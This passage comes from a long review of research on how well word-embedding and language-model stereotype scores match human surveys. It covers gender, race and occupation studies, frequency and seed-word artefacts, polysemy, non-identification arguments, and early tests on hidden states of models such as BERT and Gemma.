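| Women's share of the same occupations | 0.452 | 0.67 |
| Hispanic workers' share of occupations | 0.279 | 0.53 |
| Princeton students' stereotypes of Chinese people, 1933 to 1969 | 0.146 | 0.38 |
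| Ratings of adjectives as male or female, 1977 and 1990 | at least 0.095 | at least 0.31 |
| Asian workers' share of occupations | 0.065 | 0.25 |

The two adjective rows come closest to what psychologists mean by stereotypes, because they concern what people are like rather than what jobs they do. For the gender row, participants had rated words such as *headstrong* and *fickle* as typical of men or women, and Garg and colleagues compared these ratings with vectors trained on text from the same decade. Even for gender, the match was far weaker for character traits than for occupations. The historical vectors came from a smaller and older collection of text than Google News, which may explain part of the gap.

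The benchmark for stereotypes of Chinese people was the series of Princeton checklist studies that began in 1933. The vectors matched changes in the stereotype better than the stereotype at any one time. Traits that more students chose in 1969 than in 1933 had generally moved closer to Chinese surnames in the text (r² 0.47). This result is imprecise because it rests on at most fifteen adjectives. Garg and colleagues could not test stereotypes of Black Americans because their method identifies ethnic groups by surname, and Black and white Americans share many surnames.

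### Fifty-seven kinds of people

The comparisons so far cover few traits, and each team used its own vectors and formula. Joseph and Morgan (2020), in *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs About People?*, varied the traits, vectors and formulas together. They chose 57 words for kinds of people, including *judge*, *thug*, *daughter*, *Republican* and *Arab*, and surveyed 247 people on Mechanical Turk. Each respondent answered questions about four of the words, so every word had answers from 15 people.

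The questions covered 17 dimensions. Respondents used sliders to place each kind of person between bad and good, powerless and powerful, slow and fast, young and old, and male and female. They estimated what percentage of people of each kind belong to each of five racial or ethnic groups. They also said how strongly each word made them think of seven areas of life, such as medicine, politics and family. Joseph and Morgan then computed scores for the same words with twelve sets of published vectors, several lists of seed words and five ways of placing a word on an axis. They repeated the comparison with three older surveys, the largest of which covered 654 kinds of people.

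Across all these combinations, the correlation between scores and survey answers averaged 0.32. A correlation of that size accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the survey averages. The average includes some poor combinations. The choice of vectors could lower the correlation by as much as 0.35, although the differences were smaller among vectors with 300 numbers per word. No set of vectors was best on every dimension, and nine of the twelve were best on at least one.

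The choice of seed words mattered less, except for gender, where using the labels from the survey's own scale instead of words such as *he* and *she* lowered the correlation by about 0.5. The survey's labels seem like the obvious choice and worked reasonably well on other dimensions, so a researcher would need survey data to discover that they fail for gender.

How well the scores matched the survey depended most on the dimension. Associations with medicine, family and gender matched best, the scale from bad to good was in between, and race, ethnicity and age matched worst. Part of this ranking reflects what words mean rather than what people believe about groups. *Mother*, *son* and *lady* are male or female by definition, and a surgeon works in medicine, so a score can match the survey on such words without detecting any stereotype. However, the gender scores also matched an older survey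 of 287 occupations well, and fewer of those words are gendered by definition.

Joseph and Morgan found that most of the differences in how well the vectors matched the survey on each dimension follow from how much the survey averages vary on that dimension. The correlation between this variance and the quality of the match was 0.91. Gender averages ranged from almost always male to almost always female. Estimates of the percentage who are Black varied much less, and the two highest were 47 per cent for criminals and 42 per cent for thugs.

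A small variance lowers the correlation partly through survey error. Suppose individual answers on a scale from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of 20. An average of 15 answers then has a standard error of about 5. If the true averages for different groups have a standard deviation of 10, a perfect score would correlate with the measured averages at

√(10² / (10² + 5²)) ≈ 0.89

If the true averages have a standard deviation of only 3, the same perfect score would reach just

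√(3² / (3² + 5²)) ≈ 0.51

Errors in the vectors lower both figures further. These numbers are invented, but they show that a low correlation for race does not necessarily mean that text contains less information about race than about gender. The groups in the survey may be too similar on the race dimension for 15 answers each to distinguish them.

The result therefore depends on which groups a researcher includes, so a correlation from one study cannot serve as a general accuracy rating for a set of vectors. Joseph and Morgan point out that including words with strong racial associations and no gender associations might well have reversed the ranking. They also give an example using vectors from which other researchers had tried to remove gender bias. The gender scores from these vectors had a correlation with people's beliefs of only 0.05 for a list of occupations, but 0.4 for the 57 kinds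 of people.

In the study's second survey, 402 people answered questions such as which of four kinds of people is most likely to be seen with a mother. The dimensions that best explained their choices also had the most variance. Vectors therefore match surveys best on the distinctions people use most when deciding what to call someone.

Joseph and Morgan used a ranking test for individual beliefs. For example, they took every kind of person that respondents clearly rated as younger or older than a boy, and checked whether the vectors put each one on the same side. On average, 74.9 per cent of these comparisons were correct, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. For the three older surveys, the figure ranged from 71.4 to 82.1 per cent and was highest for the gender of occupations.

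These percentages are optimistic because Joseph and Morgan first used the survey to choose the best vectors, seed words and formula for each dimension. A researcher without a survey cannot do this. The average correlation of 0.32 is pessimistic because it includes combinations that a careful researcher would avoid. A new application would probably perform between the two.

The vectors ranked extreme beliefs almost perfectly and moderate ones much less reliably. This is partly an effect of the test, because a group at the end of a scale is far from most other groups, so even a rough measure will put it on the correct side of them. People also tend to agree more about extreme beliefs, since an average can only be near the end of a scale if nearly everyone answers near that end. Position on the scale, agreement, word frequency and number of meanings together explained about a third of the differences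 in accuracy, and the rest is unexplained. For example, the vectors ranked *thug* and *criminal* perfectly on association with Black people but did badly on *liberal*, which was similar on the other measures.

*The Geometry of Culture* (Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans, 2019), a study of how Americans understood social class over the twentieth century, first reported the link between variance and accuracy. Kozlowski and colleagues placed words on semantic axes such as rich minus poor. *Banker* and *lawyer* were near the rich end, and *nanny* and *carpenter* near the poor end. According to Joseph and Morgan, Kozlowski and colleagues tested 59 concepts on 20 dimensions and found that longer lists of seed words generally gave better measurements. Lecture slides from Complexity Explorer (2023) compare a survey with Google News vectors and report a correlation for gender of 0.87 with simple survey averages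 and 0.93 with weighted ones. Among personal characteristics, the method works best for gender, so these figures are a poor guide to how well it works for class or race.

### Twenty-five languages

A stereotype can be stronger in one society than in another, and a good score should reflect this. Lewis and Lupyan (2020), in *Gender stereotypes are reflected in the distributional structure of 25 languages*, tested whether speakers of languages with stronger gender associations hold stronger associations themselves. Caliskan and Lewis describe the method in *Social biases in word embeddings and their relation to human cognition*. Native speakers translated the words from the IAT on gender, careers and family, with words such as *man* and *woman* replacing the English first names. In languages with grammatical gender, some words have a male and a female form, such as Spanish *niños* and *niñas*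 (children). Lewis and Lupyan compared male forms only with male words and female forms only with female words, to reduce the effect of grammar on the result.

In 22 of the 25 languages, the vectors associated men more with careers and women more with the home. Lewis and Lupyan averaged the results of more than 650,000 Implicit Association Tests by language. The strength of the association in a language's vectors correlated moderately with its strength among speakers. Participants from Sweden and Mexico had relatively weak associations, and those from the Netherlands and Brazil relatively strong ones. The language scores were also related to differences between men and women in preferences, such as willingness to take risks, and in confidence about science and technology.

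In a Carnegie Mellon University announcement, Lupyan says that the relationship persists under various statistical controls and that this suggests language influences people's associations. Caliskan and Lewis add that people's associations almost certainly also shape what they write. A proxy can work whichever way the influence runs, because it only has to be higher where the stereotype is stronger.

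The announcement also mentions criticism of the IAT for low reliability. This matters less for averages over many people, because much of the noise in individual results cancels out. A bigger limitation is that there are only 25 languages, so a few unusual ones can change a correlation noticeably. Related languages such as Danish, Norwegian and Swedish are also not fully independent cases. In addition, different societies can share a language. Mexicans and Spaniards may differ in how they see working women, but a single set of Spanish vectors gives both countries the same score.

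### What readers perceive

When a score and a survey disagree, the text may not contain the stereotype or the score may misrepresent the text, and comparing the score with the survey cannot show which. Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Associations Measured = Stereotypes Conveyed?*, tested the score against the text by asking readers what impression of a group the text gave them.

Müller and colleagues searched about 700,000 German news articles for indirect associations between Italians and either admiration or fear. An indirect association consists of two sentences linked by a shared word. For example, one sentence might mention an Italian actor, and another might describe an actor's performance as admirable. The word *actor* links Italians to admiration, though neither sentence describes Italians as admirable. For fear, the linking word might be *escalation*. They collected 347 such pairs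 for each emotion, along with control pairs that had no link to either. They could not find enough fearful sentences about Italians, so they took sentences about Spaniards and changed the nationality to Italian.

To check the scores, the researchers removed every mention of Italians from the articles, added one set of sentences and trained GloVe on the result. They did this a hundred times for each set, because vectors based on about 300 mentions are unstable. The typical scores were in the expected order, with the control set between admiration and fear. The control scores were closer to the admiration scores and overlapped with them in some runs.

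Next, 1,937 German-speaking volunteers each read 50 sentences from one of the sets and rated how the sentences portrayed Italians. Readers of the fear sentences found the portrayal more negative and more fearful than the control group did, and readers of the admiration sentences found it more positive and more admiring. The set they read accounted for 16 to 21 per cent of the variation in ratings, far more than the 2 per cent the study was designed to detect. Contrary to one prediction, the admiration sentences did not make Italians seem less frightening than the control sentences did. The vector score has a single axis from fear to admiration, so more of one means less of the other, but the readers' ratings did not follow this pattern.

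This experiment supports using scores to describe what a body of text conveys, but the readers may have responded to the text's overall tone rather than to an indirect association. They saw both sentences of each pair, including the ones that openly mentioned fear or admiration but not Italians. Fifty sentences with that many frightening words could make the whole collection seem hostile, and readers might extend this impression to the one nationality that kept appearing. Showing only the sentences about Italians would have been a stricter test. The study also covered only one group, which German newspapers portray in a fairly balanced way, and most of the readers were highly educated.

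The readers judged the text, not their own or their society's beliefs about Italians. Even a perfect match would therefore not show whether newspaper readers come to share the association.

### Where the match is good and where it is poor

The scores are most reliable for gender, particularly the gender of occupations. They match surveys well there because occupations differ widely in how male or female people consider them, people largely agree about these differences, and English marks gender with pronouns in almost any text about a person. These advantages are weaker for character traits, and the correlation of about 0.3 for male and female adjectives suggests that the success with occupations does not extend to traits.

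Results for race and ethnicity are poorer and harder to interpret. Survey answers often varied little, and different studies used surnames, first names or group labels to represent the groups. The survey questions also differed. Joseph and Morgan asked what share of thugs are Black, which is different from asking whether people see Black people as threatening. In the same study, only one of the twelve sets of vectors consistently matched beliefs about age, and it drew on ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge.

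Davani and colleagues used GloVe to rank social groups on warmth and competence by the vectors of the groups' names. None of the comparisons above tests that exact use. On the closest scales, bad to good and powerless to powerful, the match was moderate. But good is broader than warm, and a powerful person may not seem competent.

If warmth and competence behave like the other dimensions, the scores should separate groups at opposite ends of a dimension, such as rich and homeless people on competence. They would be much less reliable for groups near the middle, which included Black people, Muslims and gay men in the survey by Fiske and colleagues.

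## What the scores pick up besides stereotypes

Random noise in a stereotype score lowers its correlation with a survey, but a systematic error can raise it. If something other than stereotypes affects the score and also varies with people's attitudes, it will make the score correlate with the survey even if the score doesn't measure stereotypes. Researchers have traced such errors to how common the words are, the topics writers discuss when they mention a group, the choice of seed words, and words with several meanings.

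### Rare names and unpleasant words

In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict Anti-black Bias across Regions*, Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) tested whether WEAT scores from an area's tweets match the racial attitudes of the people who live there. They took a random sample of tweets from 2010 to 2014, removed retweets and used location information to assign the rest to US metropolitan areas. The final dataset had 1.12 billion tweets from 214 areas.

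Many areas had too few tweets to train good vectors from scratch, so Van Loon and colleagues trained word2vec on about a million tweets from all the areas together, then continued the training separately on 500,000 tweets from each area. They did this five times and averaged the scores. They took the names and the pleasant and unpleasant words from Caliskan and colleagues. A higher score meant that African American names were closer to unpleasant words than European American names were.

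The scores were compared with five measures for each area. Implicit bias was the average result on the race Implicit Association Test, and explicit bias was how much more warmly the same participants said they felt towards European Americans than towards African Americans. Racial resentment and opposition to affirmative action came from white respondents to a national survey. The fifth measure was residential segregation.

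| Control variables | Implicit bias | Explicit bias | Racial resentment | Opposition to affirmative action | Residential segregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23* | 0.23* | −0.19* | −0.23* | −0.19* |
| Standard controls | 0.22* | 0.14* | −0.10* | −0.18* | −0.12* |
| Black share of population | 0.12* | 0.16* | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Black share of names | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

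The first row contains correlations, and the others contain regression coefficients on the same scale. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

The standard controls, including poverty, education, population density and region, hardly changed the result for implicit bias. By itself, that would probably suggest that WEAT had detected regional prejudice. But in the first row, areas with higher WEAT scores had *less* racial resentment and *less* opposition to affirmative action, which makes little sense if the score measures hostility towards Black people.

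The frequency of the names explains this pattern better. People tweet Black names more often in areas where more Black people live. In the preprint, van Loon and colleagues report that the Black share of the population accounts for over half of the variation in the Black share of names. Where few Black people live, the names are rare and the WEAT score is high. Some of the attitude measures rise with the size of the Black population and others fall, so the WEAT score correlates with all of them. Once the regression includes the frequency of Black names, none of the five relationships is significant.

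A weak real relationship could remain despite the coefficient of only 0.06, because the standard error of a small correlation across 214 areas is about 0.07. The coefficient for segregation is also no smaller than with the other controls. Still, in this analysis the score added no reliable information to a simple count of names.

Van Loon and colleagues attribute the link between rare names and unpleasant words to two known patterns. People use positive words more often than negative ones, and word embeddings tend to group words of similar frequency together. Rare words should therefore be closer to negative words, on average, and common words closer to positive ones.

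### Scores from shuffled text

Word embeddings tend to group words by frequency even when trained on meaningless text. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) put all 1.7 billion words of the English Wikipedia in random order and trained word2vec and GloVe on the result. Shuffling preserves how often each word occurs but destroys its contexts, and with them any stereotypes, so the average gender score should be the same for common and rare words.

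The scores became more male as words became more common, and the effect was large for words with more than about 10,000 occurrences. In GloVe, rare words tended to score as female. Valentini and colleagues suspect that this happens because the gender words themselves differ in frequency, since *he* occurs 11.8 million times in the text and *she* 3.5 million times.

In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022), Valentini, Sosa and colleagues deleted random sentences containing *he* until it occurred a million, 100,000 or 10,000 times, while *she* stayed about as common as before. Random deletion doesn't change the kinds of sentences in which *he* appears, but the scores changed substantially. In GloVe, common words moved towards the more common pronoun and rare words towards the rarer one. When *he* was rare enough, *war* and *battle* scored as more female than *hostess*.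 The same happened with the pairs *african* and *european*, and *rich* and *poor*.

The shuffled text also helps explain how the error arises in word2vec. During the first pass through the text, the vectors of rare words barely move from their random starting positions, while common words get many more updates from a broad mix of neighbours. Because shuffling removes the real contexts that would tell common words apart, their vectors end up similar, and by the end of training the vectors differ mainly by word frequency. Real contexts weaken this effect but do not remove it. In vectors trained on the original Wikipedia text, the two directions with the most variation were also strongly related to frequency.

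Scores for social groups are prone to this error because group names differ greatly in frequency. In the Wikipedia text that Valentini and colleagues used, *man* occurs 443,881 times. It also had the highest competence score of the group terms in the study by Davani and colleagues. This is a reason to check whether frequency produced the score, though it doesn't show that it did.

### The setting in which writers mention a group

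Suppose a newspaper mentions immigrants mainly in articles about work visas. *Immigrants* will often occur near *skilled* and *qualified* because visa rules use these words. The word's competence score will rise even if no writer has expressed an opinion about how able immigrants are.

Crime reports can have a similar effect. According to *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases*, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the closest word to *black_male* in vectors trained on Google News was *assaulted*. Police use phrases like "black male" to describe victims as well as suspects, so the closeness may come from the type of article that uses the phrase. The association could still matter socially, since readers may learn it from what newspapers choose to cover, but it is weak evidence that the writers believe it.

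Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, estimated how much a text's topic can account for its score. They took short comments that people had labelled by emotion and computed a gratitude score for each from its sentence vector. A numerical summary of each comment's vocabulary, which they treated as its topic, accounted for 78 per cent of the variation in the score, while length and style, such as the number of exclamation marks, accounted for 2 per cent.

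However, the 78 per cent overstates the error, because the vocabulary of a comment such as "Thanks!!" is also how it expresses gratitude. A model that used only the vocabulary summary and the length and style features ranked a grateful comment above an ungrateful one 96.6 per cent of the time, so these supposed nuisance factors contain information about gratitude itself. Stereotypes present the same difficulty. People may consider professors clever partly because of the work professors do, and a correction that removed everything related to universities would also remove some of the stereotype.

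### Choosing the seed words

Researchers often reuse seed words from earlier studies. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 lists from 18 highly cited papers and found that seven of the papers had taken lists from previous work on bias. Some lists contained words that could distort a score on their own. One list of unpleasant words included *cancer*, *jail* and *poverty*, which may occur more often near the names of some groups because of those groups' circumstances. A list for domestic work included *mom*, so any word close to *mom* would seem close to housework. A list for ugliness included *fat* and *wrinkled*, which builds a stereotype about weight and age into the measure.

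Antoniak and Mimno tested how much the choice of word list matters by imagining a researcher who wants to know whether reviews of romance novels portray women more negatively than reviews of history books and biographies. They trained word2vec on both sets of reviews and measured how close the female words in six published lists were to unpleasant words. One list began with *woman*, *women* and *she*, while another included *nanny* and *socialite*. The lists gave similar results for the romance reviews but very different ones for history and biography. The two genres looked alike with some lists and considerably different with others, so the choice of list could determine the researcher's conclusion.

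Another test checked whether pairs of opposite words define a consistent direction. If they do, the difference between *richest* and *poorest* should resemble the differences between other such pairs, and shuffling the partners should make the differences less consistent. This held for gender, but for social class the shuffled pairs were *more* consistent than the proper ones, which is a reason for caution about treating class as a single axis.

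Van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, rewrote the analysis from scratch and reproduced most of its results, including the disagreement between lists of female words. Antoniak and Mimno had found that an axis works less well when the two lists that define it have similar vectors. This held for Wikipedia and the *New York Times*, but the trend was almost absent or slightly reversed in the book reviews.

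A researcher can also choose seed words to get a desired result. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, applied WEAT to *door* and *curtain*. *Door* scored as more male than *curtain* when the seed words were *masculine* and *feminine*, but as more female when they were *man* and *woman*. Both tests produced the maximum effect size of 2.

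The maximum is unavoidable with only one target word on each side. If the two words have scores s₁ and s₂, the standard deviation of the scores is half the distance between them, so

effect size = (s₁ − s₂) / (|s₁ − s₂| / 2) = 2 or −2

however small the difference is. Ethayarajh and colleagues also report a p-value of 0 for both results, but this means little. Two words can be split into two sets in only two ways, and neither split can exceed the larger difference. Longer lists of target words avoid both problems. They do not necessarily prevent the change of direction, which came from replacing one reasonable pair of gender words with another.

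Ethayarajh and colleagues also showed that WEAT implicitly requires the opposing seed words to be equally common. More common words tend to have longer vectors, and cosine similarity divides by length. Suppose a neutral word has a vector of length 3 and a dot product of 6 with both *he* and *she*. If the vector for *he* has length 5 and the one for *she* has length 4, the cosines are 6/15 = 0.4 and 6/12 = 0.5, and the neutral word appears female. This calculation holds only if the vectors reproduce the counts exactly. Real vectors do not, so it cannot predict the size or direction of the error in practice. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider the problem less serious for gender, where pairs such as *man* and *woman* are about equally common, than for pleasant and unpleasant words.

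### Words with more than one meaning

A word's vector combines all of its meanings. *Black* and *white* are colours as well as racial labels, and *Japanese* can refer to a language or a people. If writers often call a language difficult, for example, the vector for the name of its speakers may move closer to the vector for *difficult*.

In *Sense Embeddings are also Biased*, Zhou, Kaneko and Bollegala (2022) measured this using embeddings that have a separate vector for each meaning of a word. They scored how strongly each meaning leaned towards unpleasant or pleasant words, where 0 means no bias. The table shows the results for two sets of embeddings, LMMS and ARES.

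| | LMMS | ARES |
|---|---|---|
| *black*, all meanings combined | 5.36 | 5.40 |
| *black* as a race | 4.64 | 5.67 |
| *black* as a colour | 1.64 | 4.83 |
| Nationality words, all meanings combined | 7.78 | 6.94 |
| Nationality words, for the people | 7.01 | 5.75 |
| Nationality words, for the language | 8.23 | 7.38 |

In LMMS, the combined score for *black* is higher than the score for either meaning in the table, so a combined score can fall outside the range of the scores for the separate meanings. In both sets, nationality words scored higher when they meant the language than when they meant the people. A researcher who interpreted the combined score as prejudice against a nationality would partly be measuring remarks about its language.

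These figures indicate that the problem exists, but they don't measure how large it is in GloVe or word2vec. Zhou and colleagues gave every meaning equal weight in the combined vector, whereas ordinary training gives more weight to more common meanings. Their test for *black* also used only five pleasant and five unpleasant words.

Choosing a less ambiguous label can help, which is why Valentini and colleagues used *african* and *european* instead of *black* and *white*. But a different label can also change the group being measured. Americans may associate different things with Africans than with Black Americans, so a score for *african* may not measure stereotypes about Black Americans.

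### The non-identification argument

Li and colleagues argue that these errors have a common cause. Text depends both on the construct a researcher wants to measure (c), such as a stereotype, and on nuisance factors (z), such as topic and style. An embedding learned only from text mixes the two, and nothing in the text marks which part is which. They call it the "proxy presumption" when researchers simply assume that a geometric quantity such as cosine similarity measures the construct.

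Their formal result concerns a model in which hidden factors, c and z, generate the text. It assumes that the factors are independent and follow a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction. With two factors, many draws from this distribution form a round cloud of points, which keeps its shape when rotated. If the model undoes the rotation when it turns the factors into text, it generates exactly the same text as before. Training that aims only to make the observed text probable therefore cannot determine which rotation is correct.

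Suppose, for example, that c is perceived competence and z is how often writers mention a group in connection with work. One of the possible rotations has the first coordinate

0.8c + 0.6z

A group with c = 1 and z = 0 would get 0.8 on this coordinate, and a group with c = 0 and z = 2 would get 1.2. A researcher who treated the coordinate as a measure of competence would rank the second group higher, although its true competence is zero.

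This proof does not apply directly to the scores in this field. Researchers measure competence by comparing the group's vector with the vectors of seed words, not by reading the first coordinate of a word vector. A rotation turns all these vectors together, so every cosine stays the same. Seed words also provide outside information about which direction represents which trait, and the proof covers only learning without such information.

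The proof's assumptions are only a limited obstacle. It assumes that the hidden factors form a round cloud, and a model can turn that cloud into word vectors of another shape. The assumption is therefore compatible with real word vectors, which vary most along directions related to frequency. The proof also assumes independence, which is unrealistic because people often write about a group in settings that match its stereotype. Without this assumption, the two influences are harder to separate.

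The counts used to train GloVe do not fully determine the cosines between its word vectors. The training equation contains only products of a word vector w and a neighbour vector u. Doubling the first coordinate of every w and halving the first coordinate of every u would leave these products unchanged, so the vectors would fit the counts equally well. But two word vectors (1, 2) and (2, 1), which have a cosine of 0.80, would become (2, 2) and (4, 1), which have a cosine of 0.86. The counts alone do not rule out such a lopsided solution, but it is unlikely in practice because GloVe treats the two sets of vectors alike during training.

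Li and colleagues' second argument is more relevant to stereotype scores because it needs no assumption about rotations or normal distributions. Suppose an ideal embedding e keeps the construct and the nuisance factors in separate coordinates. The cosine between two vectors would still combine them:

cos(e₁, e₂) = (c₁ · c₂ + z₁ · z₂) / (length of e₁ × length of e₂)

where each length also depends on both c and z. Here is an invented example with one coordinate for competence and one for the topic of work.

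| | Competence | Work topic | Cosine with *capable* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *capable* | 1 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Group A | 2 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Group B | 0 | 2 | 0.89 |

The numerator is 4 for both groups. Half of A's numerator comes from competence, while all of B's comes from the work topic, yet B gets the higher score. The problem is the seed word *capable*, which often appears in texts about work.

Li and colleagues argue that a good correlation with human judgments is not enough, because a nuisance factor can produce it, as name frequency did on Twitter. They also argue that larger models would not remove the problem by learning to separate the factors. A larger model may represent topic and style more accurately along with everything else, and a cosine over the whole vector would still mix them. These arguments don't show that a particular score is wrong, but they support testing it against the likely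 nuisance factors, which is part of the validation procedure Li and colleagues propose. They reviewed 17 influential papers that measured social concepts from text and judged that none had fully ruled out such factors.

### Frequency controls, opposite poles and longer lists

Researchers can reduce several of these errors. The simplest control for frequency is to compare words that are about equally common. *A historical evaluation of the disease avoidance theory of xenophobia* reports a stronger association with disgust for one set of group names than for another, and rules out frequency as the explanation because the two sets had statistically similar frequencies. Matching words this way is harder when a study ranks dozens of groups, but researchers can still include each name's frequency in the regression, as van Loon and colleagues did. However, if writers rarely mention a group because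 they look down on it, controlling for frequency can remove some information about the stereotype.

Another option is to skip the vectors and compare co-occurrence counts directly. Valentini and colleagues divided a word's share of the neighbours of female words by its share of the neighbours of male words, then took the logarithm. On shuffled text, this score had no clear relationship with word frequency, although it leaned slightly male throughout. It is unreliable for rare words and misses synonyms, so it lacks one of the main advantages of embeddings.

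Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed a score that uses the vectors without dividing by the length of the word's vector, so it can be compared with what the counts predict. Using it, they found that word2vec did not, on average, make most words more gendered than they were in the text, but it did exaggerate the gender association of stereotyped words such as *nurse*. This suggests that training preserves much of what is in the counts but may distort the words that a study of stereotypes is about.

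A two-pole score can cancel the effect of a topic that both poles share. In the example above, suppose *incapable* has a competence value of −1 and the same work-topic value as *capable*, 2. Its cosine is 0 with Group A and 0.89 with Group B. Subtracting these from the groups' cosines with *capable* gives A a score of 0.80 and B a score of 0, which correctly places A above B. But if *incapable* appears less often in texts about work and has a topic value of 1, B's score rises to 0.19, although its competence value is zero.

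*Whose Centre Holds?* (2026) built race axes from African and European names and placed on them 180 everyday words that should have no connection with race. On vectors trained on Wikipedia and news, at least 99 per cent of the words fell on the European side. The lean was much weaker in two other sets of vectors, and word frequency explained only a small part of the lean. The five people who rated the words for neutrality agreed poorly, but that is unlikely to account for such a lopsided result. A score of zero on an axis like this is not a neutral midpoint, so comparing words with each other is safer than interpreting the sign of a single score.

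Longer word lists reduce the influence of any one odd seed word. *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models* (Rozado, 2020) used large lists of positive and negative words to test several popular sets of word vectors. The bias against names common among African Americans remained in most of them, so it does not depend on a few badly chosen trait words. Gender bias, however, was often in the opposite direction to what earlier studies had reported. Longer lists cannot average out an error that most of their words share, such as one caused by the lower frequency of negative words.

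Researchers need to choose the words for groups as carefully as the words for traits. *Anchoring race* (2026) compared lists of names for building race axes and found that sub-Saharan African and European names gave the most stable results and the closest match to human ratings. American names generalised less well to other lists. In a study of stereotypes in the United States, the names that work best may therefore not represent the groups being studied.

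## Stereotypes in the internal representations of large language models

A word's hidden state depends on the sentence and the layer, so a researcher has to pick one of many vectors for *nurse*, or average several, before calculating a stereotype score.

### Layer, prompt and token

The largest model discussed below has 80 layers. Hidden states in the early layers mostly represent the word itself, and the model uses those in the last layer to predict the next word.

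The researcher also has to choose the text around the word. A bare template such as "This is a nurse" adds little meaning, but people rarely write such sentences. Real sentences are more natural, but their topics add meaning.

Models also split rarer words into several pieces, each with its own hidden state. Chatbots process text from left to right, so only the hidden state at the last piece reflects the whole word. Some researchers use that hidden state, and others average over every token in the prompt. Averaging over "Tell me about nurses" includes the hidden states for "Tell me about", but these are the same whichever word follows, so subtracting one pole from the other removes most of their effect from a semantic axis.

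*Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) collects another set of internal values, the outputs of every attention head. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that bring in information from other words. Their outputs total 9,216 numbers per sentence for the small model GPT-2 and 32,768 for a Llama model with one billion parameters.

Each choice can change the score. Using 80 layers and four prompts already gives 320 possible scores per word, and some will match a survey better than others by chance.

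### The first tests beyond single words

*On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) adapted WEAT by putting its words into templates such as "This is Katie" and comparing the vectors of whole sentences. Newer models seemed less biased. The effect size for the association of male names with careers and female names with family was 1.74 for averaged GloVe vectors and 0.08 for BERT, an early model that reads in both directions.

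May and colleagues warned against this reading because the results were inconsistent. BERT strongly associated men with maths and women with the arts (p = 0.00001), but the almost identical test with science instead of maths was not significant (p = 0.14). In the first GPT model, only the science test was significant. The researchers suggested that the templates might carry more meaning than intended, or that cosine similarity might not suit these models.

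In *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, Guo and Caliskan (2020) replaced the templates with random sentences from Reddit. They calculated an effect size for many samples of sentences and combined the results with a random-effects model, which estimates the average effect and how much the effect varies between contexts. All the biases they tested were significant on average, but their size varied greatly with the context, so a single template gives only one of many possible effect sizes.

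Neither study compared the scores with ratings of many groups. *Theory-Grounded Measurement of U.S. Social Stereotypes in English Language Models* (Cao, Sotnikova and colleagues, 2022) made this comparison for 25 groups and 16 pairs of opposite traits, such as cold and warm. Participants rated how American society views each group. Each group had 20 sets of answers that passed quality checks.

Cao and colleagues also introduced a measure called the sensitivity test. A model predicts the missing word in "The woman is ..." by multiplying its last hidden state by a matrix, which gives every word in the vocabulary a score. The test calculates the smallest change to this matrix that would make *incompetent* the top prediction, and compares it with the change needed when the sentence doesn't mention the group. A smaller change relative to that baseline means a stronger association between the group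 and the trait.

They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The sensitivity test did best, with a tau of 0.199 in RoBERTa, a later version of BERT. It put about 60 per cent of pairs in the right order, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. If both measures were normally distributed, this tau would correspond to an ordinary correlation of about 0.3. A version of Guo and Caliskan's test, which compares hidden states by cosine, reached only 0.019 in RoBERTa and 0.111 in BERT.

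Cao and colleagues chose a template for each model by comparing the scores with a small sample of the human ratings, and the best template differed between models. One of the two best for BERT was "[Group] should be [trait]", although the participants had rated how society sees the groups, not how the groups should be. A template can therefore match descriptive ratings even when its wording is prescriptive.

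### Token embeddings and 28 rating scales

A token embedding avoids most of these choices. It is a fixed vector that the model looks up before the first layer, so it does not depend on a prompt. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) compared token embeddings with a survey in which 1,750 Americans rated 360 words on scales such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise. Each word had about 24 ratings on each scale.

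The researchers dropped 59 words that the models split into multiple tokens, which left 301. The same rule would exclude many social groups, such as "welfare recipients" and "disabled people", which have no single token. The researchers also dropped twelve scales. The liberal–conservative scale varied too much for reliable estimates, and the deserving–undeserving scale had too few pairs of opposites, although both could matter for how people see social groups.

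For each of the remaining 28 scales, Kozlowski and colleagues took ten pairs of opposites, such as *good* and *bad* or *great* and *awful*, and calculated

axis = (1/10) Σ (pⱼ − nⱼ) / length of (pⱼ − nⱼ)

where pⱼ and nⱼ are the token embeddings of the two words in pair j. Dividing by the length gives every pair equal influence. A word's score is the cosine between its embedding and the axis.

In three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, the correlations between these scores and the human ratings ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. The results for Llama and Qwen models were similar but somewhat weaker.

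The model also reproduced relationships between the scales. People who rate a word as soft tend to rate it as kind, and words whose embeddings scored as soft also tended to score as kind. Kozlowski and colleagues calculated the correlation between every pair of scales, once from the survey and once from the embeddings of the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma. The two sets of correlations matched closely (0.82).

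Such overlaps mean a few dimensions can summarise many scales. Principal component analysis finds the combination of scales that accounts for the most variation, then the one that accounts for the most of what is left, and so on. The first three components accounted for 40 to 55 per cent of the variation in the embedding scores. If the 28 scales were unrelated, three of them would account for about 11 per cent.

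The first component ran from bad to good in both the survey and the models, but the second differed. In the survey it separated *lazy* and *soft* from *sword* and *army*, which suggests a scale from weakness to power, while in Gemma it separated *plain* from *spicy* and *fiery*. Of the three classic dimensions of word ratings (goodness, power and activity), power is probably the closest to competence, and Gemma reproduced it least well.

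### Why whitening lowered agreement

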